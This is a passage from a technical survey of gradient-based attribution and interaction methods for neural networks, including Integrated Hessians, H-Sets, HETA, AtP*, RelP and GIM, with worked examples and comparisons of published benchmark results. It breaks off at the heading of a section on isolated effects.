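The weight s ln(1/s) is 0 at both ends of the path, peaks a little over a third of the way along, and integrates to ¼. An interaction that develops only near the end of the path therefore gets very little weight. The formula for a single IG score weights the same second derivatives by 1 − s, which integrates to ½ and exceeds s ln(1/s) at every point before the end.

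IH is still valid as a division of IG's scores, which is how Janizek and colleagues derive it. Each entry measures how much feature j contributed to feature i's IG score. Janizek and colleagues also describe an entry as the contribution that the pair adds to the output, but in the simplest case, the product, this reading is off by a factor of 2.

### Measuring interactions by switching features

There is a more direct way to measure the interaction of two features. Run the model with both at the baseline, with each one switched to its value on the input, and with both switched, then combine the results:

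M(both) − M(i only) − M(j only) + M(neither)

For the running example this is 4 − 2 − 0 + 0 = 2, and for xy it is 1. The quantity equals the integral of the mixed second derivative over the whole rectangle between baseline and input, with the same weight everywhere. IH samples only the diagonal of that rectangle, with unequal weights.

Game theorists call this number a Harsanyi dividend. In general, the dividend of a set is its joint effect minus the dividends of all its smaller subsets. Dividends split any function into single effects, pair effects, triple effects and so on, without overlap. But d features have 2ᵈ subsets, so a practical index stops at pairs and has to put the effects of larger groups somewhere.

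The Shapley–Taylor index, which Sundararajan developed with Kedar Dhamdhere and Ashish Agarwal, assigns all interaction effects to pairs of features. Each single feature's score is the effect of switching it alone from the baseline. For each pair, the index averages the four-run formula over all orders of switching the features, with every feature that precedes both members of the pair already switched. Faith-Shap, by Che-Ping Tsai, Chih-Kuan Yeh and Pradeep Ravikumar, finds the single and pair scores that best predict the model's output across all subsets of features, while requiring an exact match when none or all of the features are switched.

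The table compares the methods on the running example and on the three-feature product xyz, with every feature moving from 0 to 1 in both. The IH value for a pair is the sum of its two off-diagonal entries.

| Method | a | b | Pair (a, b) | Each feature in xyz | Each pair in xyz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1/9 | 2/9 |
| Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1/3 |
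| Faith-Shap, up to pairs | 2 | 0 | 2 | −1/6 | 1/2 |
| Harsanyi dividends | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

For two features, Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap both give the isolated effects, 2 and 0, and the whole interaction, 2. Shapley–Taylor is therefore not an approximation to IH. The two differ by a factor of 2 on a plain product, and more sampling does not reduce the difference.

For the product xyz, only the dividends assign the effect to all three features together. The other methods must spread it over smaller groups, and they do so in different ways. Faith-Shap gives every feature a negative score, although no feature ever lowers the product, because those scores give the closest fit across subsets. Reporting pairwise interactions as separate terms avoids dividing the joint effects of pairs, but the joint effects of triples must still be divided.

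Methods that switch features on and off also have to define what "off" means. Sarpong and Commey distinguish between setting an absent feature to a fixed reference value, averaging over a distribution of references, and taking the model's expected output given the features that are present. The last option can create interactions that the model doesn't have. Take f = x + y, where x and y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. At the input (1, 1), the expected output is 1.5 given only x, and the same given only y. The four-run formula then gives 2 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 0 = −1, even though f has no interaction. Shapley–Taylor and Faith-Shap avoid this if they use a fixed baseline, as IH does.

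### Tests with known interactions

Janizek and colleagues tested IH on artificial data, where they knew the interactions. They generated ten independent features and made the target a weighted sum of 20 pairwise interactions, choosing the pairs at random from the 45 possible. In five versions, the interaction between two features was their product, maximum or minimum, or the hyperbolic tangent or cosine of their sum. A small network learned the target with a correlation above 0.99.

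Janizek and colleagues then used a modified version of a benchmark called Remove and Retrain. The original removes the features that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the network and measures how much worse it gets. Removing both features of a pair would also remove their separate effects, so they changed the target. They multiplied the highest-ranked interaction in it by random noise, retrained the network, and continued down the ranking. The error should grow faster when the ranking is better.

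IH beat all the heuristic methods, including Neural Interaction Detection and the plain Hessian at the input, on all five kinds of interaction. It did about as well as Shapley–Taylor and the older Shapley Interaction Index. These results support the claim that IH finds the strongest pairs, but not that it does so better than methods based on measurement.

In their preprint, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) also compared rankings directly, using five features and all ten pairs. The table shows the rank correlation with the true interactions. The overall column uses each interaction's average size across the dataset, and the single-input column uses the values for individual inputs.

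| Method | Products, overall | Products, single inputs | Min/max, overall | Min/max, single inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley Interaction Index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Hessian at the input | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |

The Hessian fails on single inputs for products because the mixed second derivative of 10xy is 10 everywhere, while the term's contribution depends on x and y. The low correlations for minima and maxima are harder to interpret. The benchmark seems to count the entire value of max(x, y) as an interaction, including the part that one feature would contribute alone. An interaction score should leave that part out, so if the benchmark does include it, even a perfect method would have a correlation below 1.

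All of these tests compare rankings, which stay the same when every entry is halved, so they can't detect that IH reports only half of a product. The tests also used only one kind of interaction at a time, or two very similar kinds. When different kinds are mixed, the ranking can change. In f = xy + 2uv⁹, with all features moving from 0 to 1, the interaction of u and v is 2 and that of x and y is 1. By the rule for exponents, IH reports 0.36 for u and v and 0.5 for x and y, which reverses the order. The benchmark wasn't built to test whether trained networks contain enough late-developing interactions for this to matter.

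IH has a clearer advantage in speed when there are many features. Janizek and colleagues timed each method computing every pairwise interaction for 1,000 inputs to a five-layer network with 5, 50 or 500 features. IH was slower than several other methods with few features but scaled better, because a GPU can compute many second derivatives in parallel, while the other methods need at least one separate forward pass for each pair. With 500 features there are 124,750 pairs, and a sampled version of the Shapley Interaction Index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours with only 200 samples, so they didn't finish that run.

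### Negation and drug combinations

The paper's best-known example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". Janizek and colleagues tested it on two networks trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. DistilBERT, a small pre-trained transformer that was 91% accurate on held-out reviews, rated the sentence positive with 98.2% confidence. A convolutional network that they trained from scratch, which was 82% accurate, rated it negative with 97.6% confidence.

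The interactions suggest why. In DistilBERT, "not" and "bad" interact positively, even though "bad" is a negative word. The convolutional network has mostly negative interactions, such as those between "movie" and both "not" and "bad". A single score for "bad" would combine the effect of its usual meaning with that of the negation, while the table shows them separately. But this is only one sentence, and the researchers chose it to illustrate the point. They also found many interactions with no intuitive explanation, and suggest that the training data may be too limited or that interactions among three or more words may be affecting the pairwise scores.

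Another of their examples shows that interactions can come from saturation of the model's output as well as from words modifying one another. In "a bad, terrible, awful, horrible movie", the four adjectives interact positively, as if each made the others less negative. DistilBERT was already 99.81% confident that "a bad movie" was negative, and the longer phrase raised this only to 99.84%. Because the probability could hardly rise further, each adjective was attributed less negative effect than it would have been alone. A model that just added up negative words and squashed the total into a probability would produce the same positive interactions. As with curvature, the metric affects the result, so an interaction score alone can't distinguish negation from saturation.

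The most useful application is probably to cancer drugs. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on 12,362 measurements of how leukaemia cells from patients responded to pairs of drugs. IG ranked the presence of the drug venetoclax as the most important feature, but its score varied widely between samples. IH traced part of this variation to the other drug in the pair. The network had learned a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, meaning the two together did less than the sum of their separate effects. A statistical test on external data supported this interaction (p = 0.0002), which also tended to be stronger in samples where a group of cancer-related genes was more active.

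Here the interaction terms explained a puzzle that a list of scores had left open, and researchers could check the explanation against independent data. Janizek and colleagues warn in the preprint that interaction scores describe the causes of the model's output, so if the model has learned a misleading correlation, the scores will reproduce it.

### H-Sets: groups of pixels

An image has far too many pixels for a table of pairs to be readable. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026), in *H-Sets*, instead use second derivatives to collect pixels into groups, then give each group one score. Their method, also called H-Sets, works as follows:

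1. Divide the image into regions with Segment Anything (SAM), a general-purpose segmentation model, and compute IG scores for the pixels.
2. Start a group from the pixel with the highest IG score that lies in one of the regions.
3. Compute the second derivatives of the class logit with respect to this pixel and every other pixel. Add the pixels whose value exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5.
4. If the group is still below its size limit, repeat step 3 from the pixels just added. The limit is 2,000 features for ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and 3,000 for CUB, a collection of bird photographs.
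5. Move on to another region and repeat until there are five groups.
6. To score a group, take random subsets of it. For each subset, average the absolute slope of the logit in the direction of that subset's change, along the path from the baseline to the image. Add up the results.

Mehrotra and colleagues use the Hessian only in step 3, to detect interactions, because second derivatives vanish where the model is saturated, which would make strong interactions look weak. The threshold applies to the signed value, so the method never selects a pair with a negative interaction, such as the one in XOR.

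The H-Sets paper describes its scores as Harsanyi dividends, but step 6 doesn't compute dividends. A dividend subtracts the effects of smaller subsets, whereas the formula for the score only adds positive numbers. For x + y, which has no interaction, the dividend of the pair is 0, but the H-Sets score is positive. The score is better understood as a measure of how strongly the model responds to a group of pixels, whether or not they interact.

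Mehrotra and colleagues tested the resulting maps with ROAD, which removes the highest-scoring pixels in stages, fills the gaps with noisy estimates, and measures how far the classifier's performance falls. A larger fall indicates a more faithful map. The table gives averages over 1,000 correctly classified images. Its last column comes from an ablation that starts each group from a random pixel instead of the one with the highest IG score.

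| Model and dataset | IG | DeepLIFT | H-Sets | H-Sets, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, ImageNet | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| DenseNet, ImageNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| MobileNet, ImageNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| VGG, CUB | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| ResNet, CUB | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| DenseNet, CUB | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
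| MobileNet, CUB | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

H-Sets outperforms IG in all eight rows, and the other interaction methods in the paper's main comparison. DeepLIFT, which uses no second derivatives and reports no interactions, outperforms H-Sets in two of the eight rows.

The ablations give reason to doubt that the Hessian contributes much. Raising the threshold on the second derivatives from 0.1 to 0.8 should change which pixels enter a group, yet the ROAD score on ImageNet with MobileNet stays between 0.37 and 0.41, with no clear trend. Mehrotra and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but it would also be expected if the second derivatives hardly mattered. The choice of starting pixel matters much more. With random starts, H-Sets beats plain IG in only three of the eight rows, which suggests that much of its success comes from the first-order scores used to pick the starting pixels.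 Removing SAM makes little difference on ImageNet, except with ResNet, and lowers three of the four scores on CUB.

None of the H-Sets ablations keeps the starting pixels and the scoring rule but replaces the Hessian with a simpler way of choosing the other pixels, such as taking the nearest ones or those with the next-highest IG scores. That comparison would show whether the Hessian is needed, which also matters because H-Sets takes 16 to 46 seconds per ImageNet image, while IG takes a quarter of a second or less.

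The same experiments include a cleaner test of a Hessian term. Two of the rival methods, CAFO and CASO, search for a small, sparse change to the image that raises the model's loss as much as possible. CAFO predicts the rise from the gradient alone, and CASO adds ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the change. Their ROAD scores are identical to two decimal places for all eight combinations of model and dataset, so the second-order term made no detectable difference for these classifiers on this measure. It did increase the time per image for VGG on ImageNet from 0.04 to 2.44 seconds.

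Mehrotra and colleagues also trained a digit classifier on images with a decoy patch that was correlated with the correct answer. H-Sets highlighted the patch, so using SAM's regions didn't force the explanation towards the digit. They attribute this result to second derivatives. But H-Sets gets its starting pixels from IG and its scores from first derivatives, so the experiment can't show that the patch was highlighted because of the Hessian.

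### HETA: a curvature score for tokens

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, bring second derivatives to language models that generate text one token at a time. HETA scores each earlier token by its contribution to the next one. The calculation has four steps:

1. Trace the attention paths from each token to the position of the prediction, taking into account the size of the vectors that the attention heads pass along. Normalise the results so that they add up to 1 over all tokens. This gives each token a weight.
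2. Estimate the curvature of the target token's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding. To do this, multiply the Hessian by random vectors of +1s and −1s that are zero outside that embedding, keep the part of each product that belongs to the same embedding, and average the sums of the absolute values.
3. Mask each token in turn and measure the KL divergence between the model's original prediction and its new one.
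4. Add the curvature and the divergence, each with an adjustable coefficient, and multiply the sum by the token's weight from step 1.

Pramanik and colleagues say that the Hessian term captures interactions, but their formula discards those between tokens. Each product in step 2 contains a token's second derivatives with every token in the prompt, and the formula keeps only the part for the token itself. This part is the curvature within one embedding, including interactions among its own coordinates. If a and b in the running example were tokens, b would get a curvature score of 0 because its own second derivative is 0, even though half of the rise in M depends on b.

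A second-order estimate of an effect multiplies the Hessian on both sides by the actual change, which gives the estimate a sign and a scale. HETA's curvature score uses random directions and absolute values instead, so it measures how sharply the log-probability bends around the current embedding. It doesn't show whether the token raises or lowers the probability, or by how much.

One of Pramanik and colleagues' motivating examples gives little support for adding a Hessian term. They point out that log(1 + eᶻ) is almost flat when z is very negative, so a gradient taken there misses the effect of a large change. But the second derivative is just as small there (both are about 0.000045 at z = −10), so adding the Hessian would hardly improve the estimate. Masking a token does measure the effect of a large change, and HETA already does that in step 3.

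One of the HETA paper's evaluations uses 2,000 prompts that join a passage from a story to a passage containing the answer to a science question. A good attribution should favour the passage with the answer. The score is the share of attribution on important tokens in that passage minus the share on important tokens in the story. HETA scored between 4.25 and 5.10 on four language models. The best rival, ReAgent, scored between 3.35 and 3.78, and IG scored below 0 on all four. The definition requires attributions to add up to 1, so no score could exceed 1, and the published numbers must be on some other scale.

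If the ordering of the methods is right, HETA finds the relevant passage more reliably than the other methods. But the comparison doesn't isolate the Hessian's effect, because HETA also differs from IG in its attention weights and masking step. Masking alone could account for much of the lead, because it directly measures how the prediction changes without a token. In these prompts, removing a key word from the science passage should affect the answer far more than removing a word from the story.

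## The case for changing the backward pass

A transformer has only a few kinds of nonlinear operation: the softmax that turns attention scores into weights, normalisation layers, activation functions, and products of two activations. Gradients are inaccurate at each of them in predictable ways, so several research groups use rules that replace the ordinary derivative with a number that better describes a large change. This takes little more computation than attribution patching and doesn't require second derivatives.

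### AtP*: recomputing attention

Kramár and colleagues looked for important components that attribution patching misses and traced many of these misses to two kinds of failure. Their variant, AtP*, adds a fix for each.

One kind involves saturated attention. An attention head scores each earlier position by multiplying a query from the current position by a key from the earlier one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights that add to 1. Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores of 6 and 0, and M is the weight on the first position, 0.998. Patching that position's key lowers its score from 6 to −6, so the weight falls by 0.995. But the softmax is almost flat at 6, so the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.03. Zhang and Wang's correction uses a Hessian-vector product (HVP) to add the curvature term, ½δᵀHδ, to the attribution-patching estimate. This HVP correction raises the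 predicted fall to just 0.21, because the second derivative at 6 is also tiny.

When the patched component is a query or a key, AtP* computes the new attention weights exactly instead of differentiating the softmax. It then multiplies the change in the attention weights by the gradient of M with respect to them. In the example, this gives the correct fall of 0.995. In a real model the estimate is still approximate, because AtP* treats everything after the attention weights as linear.

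The other failure is cancellation. Suppose a component adds 10 to M directly and subtracts 9 through a later layer, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient estimates the second contribution as −9.9, the total estimate is 0.1 and the component appears to have almost no effect. AtP* addresses this with GradDrop, which runs one backward pass per layer, blocks the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Blocking the layer with the negative contribution gives a score of 10, which raises the average. Taking absolute values discards the sign of the effect, but the sign matters little when choosing which components to patch next.

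Kramár and colleagues found that attribution patching outperformed the other fast approximations they tested, and that AtP* improved on it significantly. They also gave a way to bound the probability that AtP* missed an important component.

### RelP: relevance rules in place of gradients

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, change the backward pass through the whole network. They borrow from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts with the value of M at the output and passes it back one layer at a time, dividing each component's amount among its inputs according to their contributions. The rules aim to preserve the total at every layer. A component's share equals its activation times a coefficient, ρ, and relevance patching (RelP) uses this coefficient in place of the gradient:

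Δ̂ = ρ · δ

The coefficients come from four rules:

- In a normalisation layer, treat the divisor as a constant.
- In an activation function such as GELU, which multiplies x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, treat Φ(x) as a constant.
- In a linear layer, keep the ordinary gradient.
- Where a gated feed-forward layer multiplies two activations, halve the gradient.

LRP also has a rule that treats attention weights as constants, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it. GPT-2 and Pythia have no gated layers, so any difference between RelP and attribution patching in these models comes from the first two rules.

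A small example shows why freezing the divisor can help. Ignore the centring step and suppose that normalisation divides a vector by its length. A patch replaces (3, 4) with (5, 0), which also has length 5, so the first normalised coordinate rises from 0.6 to 1. The frozen rule predicts the correct rise, 2/5 = 0.4. The ordinary gradient predicts 0.64, because it extrapolates the change in length from a very small step, whereas the full patch leaves the length unchanged. Two similar prompts probably often give residual streams of similar length, and the residual stream is one of the places where Nanda found attribution patching worked poorly.

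The rule for activation functions has a narrower justification. It uses Φ(x), the average slope of GELU between 0 and x, so it is exact for a patch that sets x to 0. For other patches, it can be less accurate than the gradient. If x falls from 2 to 1, GELU falls by 1.11. The gradient gives an estimate of 1.09, and the rule gives 0.98.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of John-and-Mary (IOI) prompts, with logit difference as the metric. The table shows the correlation of each method's scores with activation patching. AtP is ordinary attribution patching.

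| Model | Feed-forward, AtP | Feed-forward, RelP | Residual stream, AtP | Residual stream, RelP | Attention, AtP | Attention, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
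| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP has the higher correlation in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception is attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where attribution patching already reached 0.98. The gains are largest for feed-forward layers and the residual stream, as expected from rules that target activation functions and normalisation. The gains for attention outputs are mostly small, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better rules for attention might help.

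The correlations don't show whether RelP gets the size of the effects right, because its estimates could all be half the true values and still have a correlation of 1. The correlations are also much lower in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where RelP never exceeds 0.62. With only one model of this size, it's hard to know whether the cause is model size or something specific to Qwen2-7B.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, with learned feature directions as components. These circuits were about as faithful as those from IG with ten steps, but RelP needed only one backward pass.

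### Attention self-repair

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when a head attends to several positions that carry the same information, a case that neither RelP nor AtP* addresses. Suppose two positions hold nearly identical value vectors (the information a head copies from a position) and each gets about half the attention. Lowering one position's attention score shifts attention to the other, so the head's output barely changes. Researchers use "self-repair" for cases where other parts of a model compensate for a change to one component, and Edin and colleagues call this version attention self-repair.

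The gradient of the softmax shows the same compensation. Let aⱼ be the attention score for position j, sⱼ its attention weight, and gⱼ the gradient of M with respect to that weight.

1. Raising aⱼ raises its own weight at the rate sⱼ(1 − sⱼ) and lowers every other weight sₖ at the rate sⱼsₖ.
2. By the chain rule, ∂M/∂aⱼ = gⱼsⱼ(1 − sⱼ) − Σₖ₍ₖ≠ⱼ₎ gₖsⱼsₖ.
3. The weights add up to 1, so 1 − sⱼ is the sum of the other weights. Substituting this gives

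∂M/∂aⱼ = sⱼ Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

Each term is a product, so it is small if position k gets little attention or if gⱼ and gₖ are close. Positions with similar value vectors have similar gradients. If all the positions that get substantial attention have similar value vectors, every term is small, and the gradient of the score nearly vanishes even when gⱼ is large. Edin and colleagues also prove that if the gradients are equal at all positions with weights above a threshold ε, then the gradient of each of those positions' scores is at most ε · sⱼ times the sum of |gⱼ − gₖ| over the remaining positions.

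This is the kind of OR gate Nanda describes. Edin and colleagues compare it to Judea Pearl's firing squad, in which either of two soldiers' shots would kill, so stopping one soldier at a time makes each seem to have no effect. Activation patching of single scores has the same problem as the gradient, so estimating each score's isolated effect more accurately wouldn't solve it.

### Three changes to the backward pass

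Edin and colleagues designed Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM) to estimate what happens when interacting components change together. GIM changes three calculations in the backward pass and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

**Softmax temperature.** GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2, recomputes the attention weights, and uses these flatter weights in the softmax gradient. Positions that got almost no attention get more, and their values usually differ from those of the main positions, so the terms in the sum no longer all vanish.

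Take three positions with scores of 5, 5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and let M be the head's output. The table shows what happens when one or both of the high scores drop to 0.

| | One score drops | Both scores drop |
|---|---|---|
| True change in M | −0.003 | −0.330 |
| Ordinary gradient | −0.008 | −0.017 |
| Gradient with temperature 2 | −0.095 | −0.189 |

If an implementation also divides the gradient by the temperature, as the exact derivative of the flattened softmax would, the values in the last row are halved. The temperature rule gets much closer to the joint effect but greatly overstates the effect of lowering one score. It also does not depend on the size of the patch, so it can overstate the effects of small changes when there is no self-repair.

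**Frozen normalisation.** GIM, like RelP, treats the divisor in each normalisation layer as a constant, but Edin and colleagues give a different reason. Removing one component from the residual stream shortens the vector, so normalisation enlarges what remains, which is another form of self-repair. For example, when (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), the second normalised coordinate rises from 0.8 to 1. The frozen rule leaves out this rise by design, but the rise is part of the isolated effect that activation patching measures.

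**Division at products.** When one activation feeds both factors of a product, the gradient counts its contribution through each. Edin and colleagues give an example in which X = 3 is multiplied by a weight of 4 to make a query and by a weight of 5 to make a key:

1. The query is 12, the key is 15, and the attention score is 12 · 15 = 180.
2. Setting X to 0 makes the score 0, so the true change is 180.
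3. By the product rule, the gradient is 4 · 15 + 12 · 5 = 120.
4. Multiplying the gradient by the change of 3 gives 360, twice the true change.

GIM divides the gradient by 2, which gives 180. It does this at the products of queries and keys, of attention weights and values, and of the two branches of a gated feed-forward layer.

IG and the HVP correction also return 180 here, without a special rule. The score is 20X², with a slope of 40X. Between 0 and 3 the slope averages 60, so IG gives 3 · 60 = 180. The second derivative is 40, so the correction is ½ · 40 · 3² = 180, and subtracting it from the overestimate of 360 leaves 180. (It is subtracted because X is moving down from 3, so the first-order change is −360 and the correction is positive.)

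The three methods don't all agree when the patch sets X to a value other than 0. If X falls from 3 to 2, the score falls from 180 to 80, a change of 100. The gradient predicts 120, and IG and the HVP correction both predict 100. GIM predicts 60, which is less accurate than the uncorrected gradient. Halving is also wrong when only one factor depends on the component. If X affected the query but not the key, the ordinary gradient would be exact and GIM's estimate would be half the true effect.

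Edin and colleagues acknowledge the second problem, calling the division an oversimplification because a component's output may affect queries more than keys, or the reverse. They describe the temperature rule as a naive solution that assumes every perturbation changes all the interacting scores. They leave to future work a deeper theory of why the three modifications help.

### Results on input tokens

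GIM was the best method on average in a circuit-finding benchmark, but its most detailed results are for input tokens. Edin and colleagues tested seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets covering question answering, fact checking, sentiment and hate speech. The baseline for every token was the embedding of a space. Comprehensiveness measures how far the output falls as they replaced the highest-scoring tokens with spaces. Sufficiency measures how far it falls when they replaced the lowest-scoring tokens first. Good attributions have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency.

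GIM had higher comprehensiveness than IG in 37 of the 42 combinations of model and dataset. IG scored higher in three, all with Gemma-2-2B. But IG's comprehensiveness with Qwen-2.5-1.5B looks suspiciously low: it was between 0 and 0.03 on five of the six datasets, while DeepLIFT scored 0.20 to 0.49. A numerical problem in the integration might explain this better than a weakness of IG itself.

AttnLRP, a version of LRP for transformers, was the closest competitor. Edin and colleagues ran it on five of the models, for 30 comparisons. GIM had better comprehensiveness in 17, AttnLRP in 9, and they tied in 4. For sufficiency, the counts were 21, 5 and 4. Many of the differences are smaller than the reported standard deviations.

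Edin and colleagues then removed each modification in turn on five models. The table averages their published results over the 30 combinations of model and dataset.

| Modification removed | Mean fall in comprehensiveness | Mean rise in sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Division at products | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| Frozen normalisation | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Softmax temperature | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The first two modifications clearly contribute meaningfully, but the temperature rule, the new part of the method, makes little difference on average, although Edin and colleagues conclude that all three contribute meaningfully. Removing the rule raised comprehensiveness in 9 of the 30 cases. The value of the temperature also seems to matter little for some models. On a dataset of scientific claims, comprehensiveness for Llama-3.2-3B stayed between 0.72 and 0.74 at every temperature from 1 (which has no effect) to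 100.

The modifications work better together than separately. On yes/no questions with Gemma-2-2B, the ordinary gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.09. Adding only the frozen normalisation gave 0.08, only the temperature rule 0.09, only the division 0.44, and all three together 0.59. Edin and colleagues expect this to hold for circuits too because the gradient calculations are the same, but they didn't repeat the ablation there. The temperature rule might matter more for circuits, where the components include the heads' queries and keys.

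### Testing the temperature rule

Edin and colleagues also tested whether the temperature rule approximates joint ablation. They selected heads' attention patterns in three steps:

1. Keep the patterns that contain at least one of the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by weight times gradient.
2. Among these, keep the patterns with at least two weights above 0.01.
3. Count a pattern as self-repair if the gradients at those positions vary by less than 10% of their mean, measured by the standard deviation.

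They found self-repair in every input, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, ablating the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each separately. The temperature rule was closer to this joint effect than the ordinary gradient was. The result also held for three scores at once and, in the models they checked, for cut-offs of 5% and 20%.

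This is good evidence that attention self-repair is common. It's weaker evidence for the rule, because the selection keeps only patterns in which the positions' gradients nearly match. The softmax formula implies that the ordinary gradient will be too small there, so many rules that enlarge it would look better on these patterns. Edin and colleagues had also developed the rule by choosing techniques that approximated joint ablation well, so the test isn't independent. The rule may exaggerate effects on patterns without self-repair, and it would be useful to test it on those too.

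### GIM and the Hessian correction on isolated effects

Zhang and Wang compared GIM with their HVP correction on the isolated effects of attention heads. GIM had significantly larger errors than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 model-task combinations. The table shows some of the errors, measured as before on the five heads with the largest true effects. The last column uses a version of the HVP correction that splits the patch into five steps.

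| Model and task | Attribution patching | GIM | Five-step HVP correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 18.1% | 54.7% | 3.0% |
| GPT-2, Greater-Than | 44.1% | 41.4% | 23.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 34.1% | 18.0% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 75.1% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 77.7% | 40.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 30.6% | 3.5% |

GIM was also worse than attribution patching at identifying the most important heads. On factual recall in Llama-3.1-8B, GIM found 24.4% of the true top five, while attribution patching found 46.2%. Zhang and Wang don't conclude that GIM fails at its own purpose, which is to find faithful sets of edges.

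But another comparison in the same paper seems to show the opposite. On 20 prompts with Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads fell from 4.4% to 2.6% with GIM, 2.9% with AtP* and 1.0% with the HVP correction. For neurons read before the activation function, it fell from 35.2% to 31.4% with GIM, 33.8% with AtP* and 11.7% with the HVP correction.

Much of the difference probably comes from how the two experiments measure error. The 13-task comparison covers only the five heads with the largest effects. The 20-prompt comparison seems to report the error for a typical component. Attribution patching has an error of 4.4% on one measure and 68.7% on the other, with the same model and apparently the same kind of factual prompts. GIM could therefore improve the estimates for most heads while making them worse for the few with the largest effects.

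The two comparisons may also have used different versions of GIM. For the 20-prompt comparison, Zhang and Wang describe only a change to the softmax gradient, not frozen normalisation or division at products. Dividing by 2 at every product should make a typical error of 2.6% hard to achieve and should also distort the ranking of heads. In GPT-2's IOI circuit, some heads write directly to the output, while others act mainly by changing the queries of later heads. GIM leaves the direct gradient undivided but divides the gradient through a later query by 4, because that path crosses two products. The temperature rule then changes that gradient again. If the 13-task comparison used all three modifications, this could explain much of the error, but Zhang and Wang don't test them separately.

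Their description of AtP* raises a similar doubt, because their results may be for a somewhat different method. They say AtP* linearises the softmax, whereas Kramár and colleagues' fix recomputes it. They also list AtP* as needing the same compute as attribution patching, although GradDrop needs a backward pass for each layer.

Zhang and Wang's broader objection is that AtP* and GIM use only local curvature, while most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds. They support this by showing that correcting a neuron's score with the second derivative of its own activation function produces errors above 750%. But neither AtP* nor GIM makes that correction. GIM changes the gradient at every softmax, normalisation layer and product between the component and the output, so it does act on the downstream network. A better objection is that GIM's rules are the same for every patch,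 whereas the HVP correction depends on the direction and size of δ.

Another option is to learn the corrections. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a few components account for most of the error in attribution patching, and that each component's error is consistent across prompts for the same task. They measure a small set of components exactly and use the errors to correct the scores of the others. This requires some activation patching, but not a rule for each operation.

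## Isolated or joint effects as the standard of truth

GIM had larger errors than plain attribution patching when Zhang and Wang compared both with the measured effects of single attention heads, but it did well in tests that change many components at once. These results are compatible because the standard of truth was isolated effects in the first comparison and joint effects in the other tests.

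In the running example, M = a + a² + 2ab with both components moving from 0 to 1, the isolated effects are 2 for a and 0 for b. IG along the joint path gives 3 for a and 1 for b. Shapley values give the same result, here by averaging the scores from moving a first (2 for a, 2 for b) and from moving b first (4 for a, 0 for b).

If the isolated effects are the truth, IG has a mean absolute error of 1, while attribution patching, with scores of 1 and 0, has an error of 0.5. IG then looks worse than an uncorrected gradient, even though it divides the joint effect exactly as intended. If the Shapley values are the truth, IG's error is 0, attribution patching's is 1.5, and even a perfect measurement of the isolated effects has an error of 1.

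More accurate methods can't remove this conflict. To predict every patch in the example, the scores for a and b would have to be 2 and 0 but add up to 4.

Zhang and Wang also tested Integrated Hessians (IH) against isolated effects, and its poor result may come from leaving out part of IH rather than from a difference in aims. On the IOI task in GPT-2, its error was about 10%, compared with 3% for the five-step HVP correction. Zhang and Wang explain that IH gives the second-order term a weight of about ¼, while a Taylor expansion needs ½. But when only one component moves, IH's diagonal entry also contains an averaged first-order term, which supplies the missing quarter. For a alone, the first-order term is 1.5 and the second-order term is 0.5, which add up to the isolated effect of 2. Adding only the quarter-weighted curvature to the attribution-patching estimate gives 1.5.

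### The case for isolated effects
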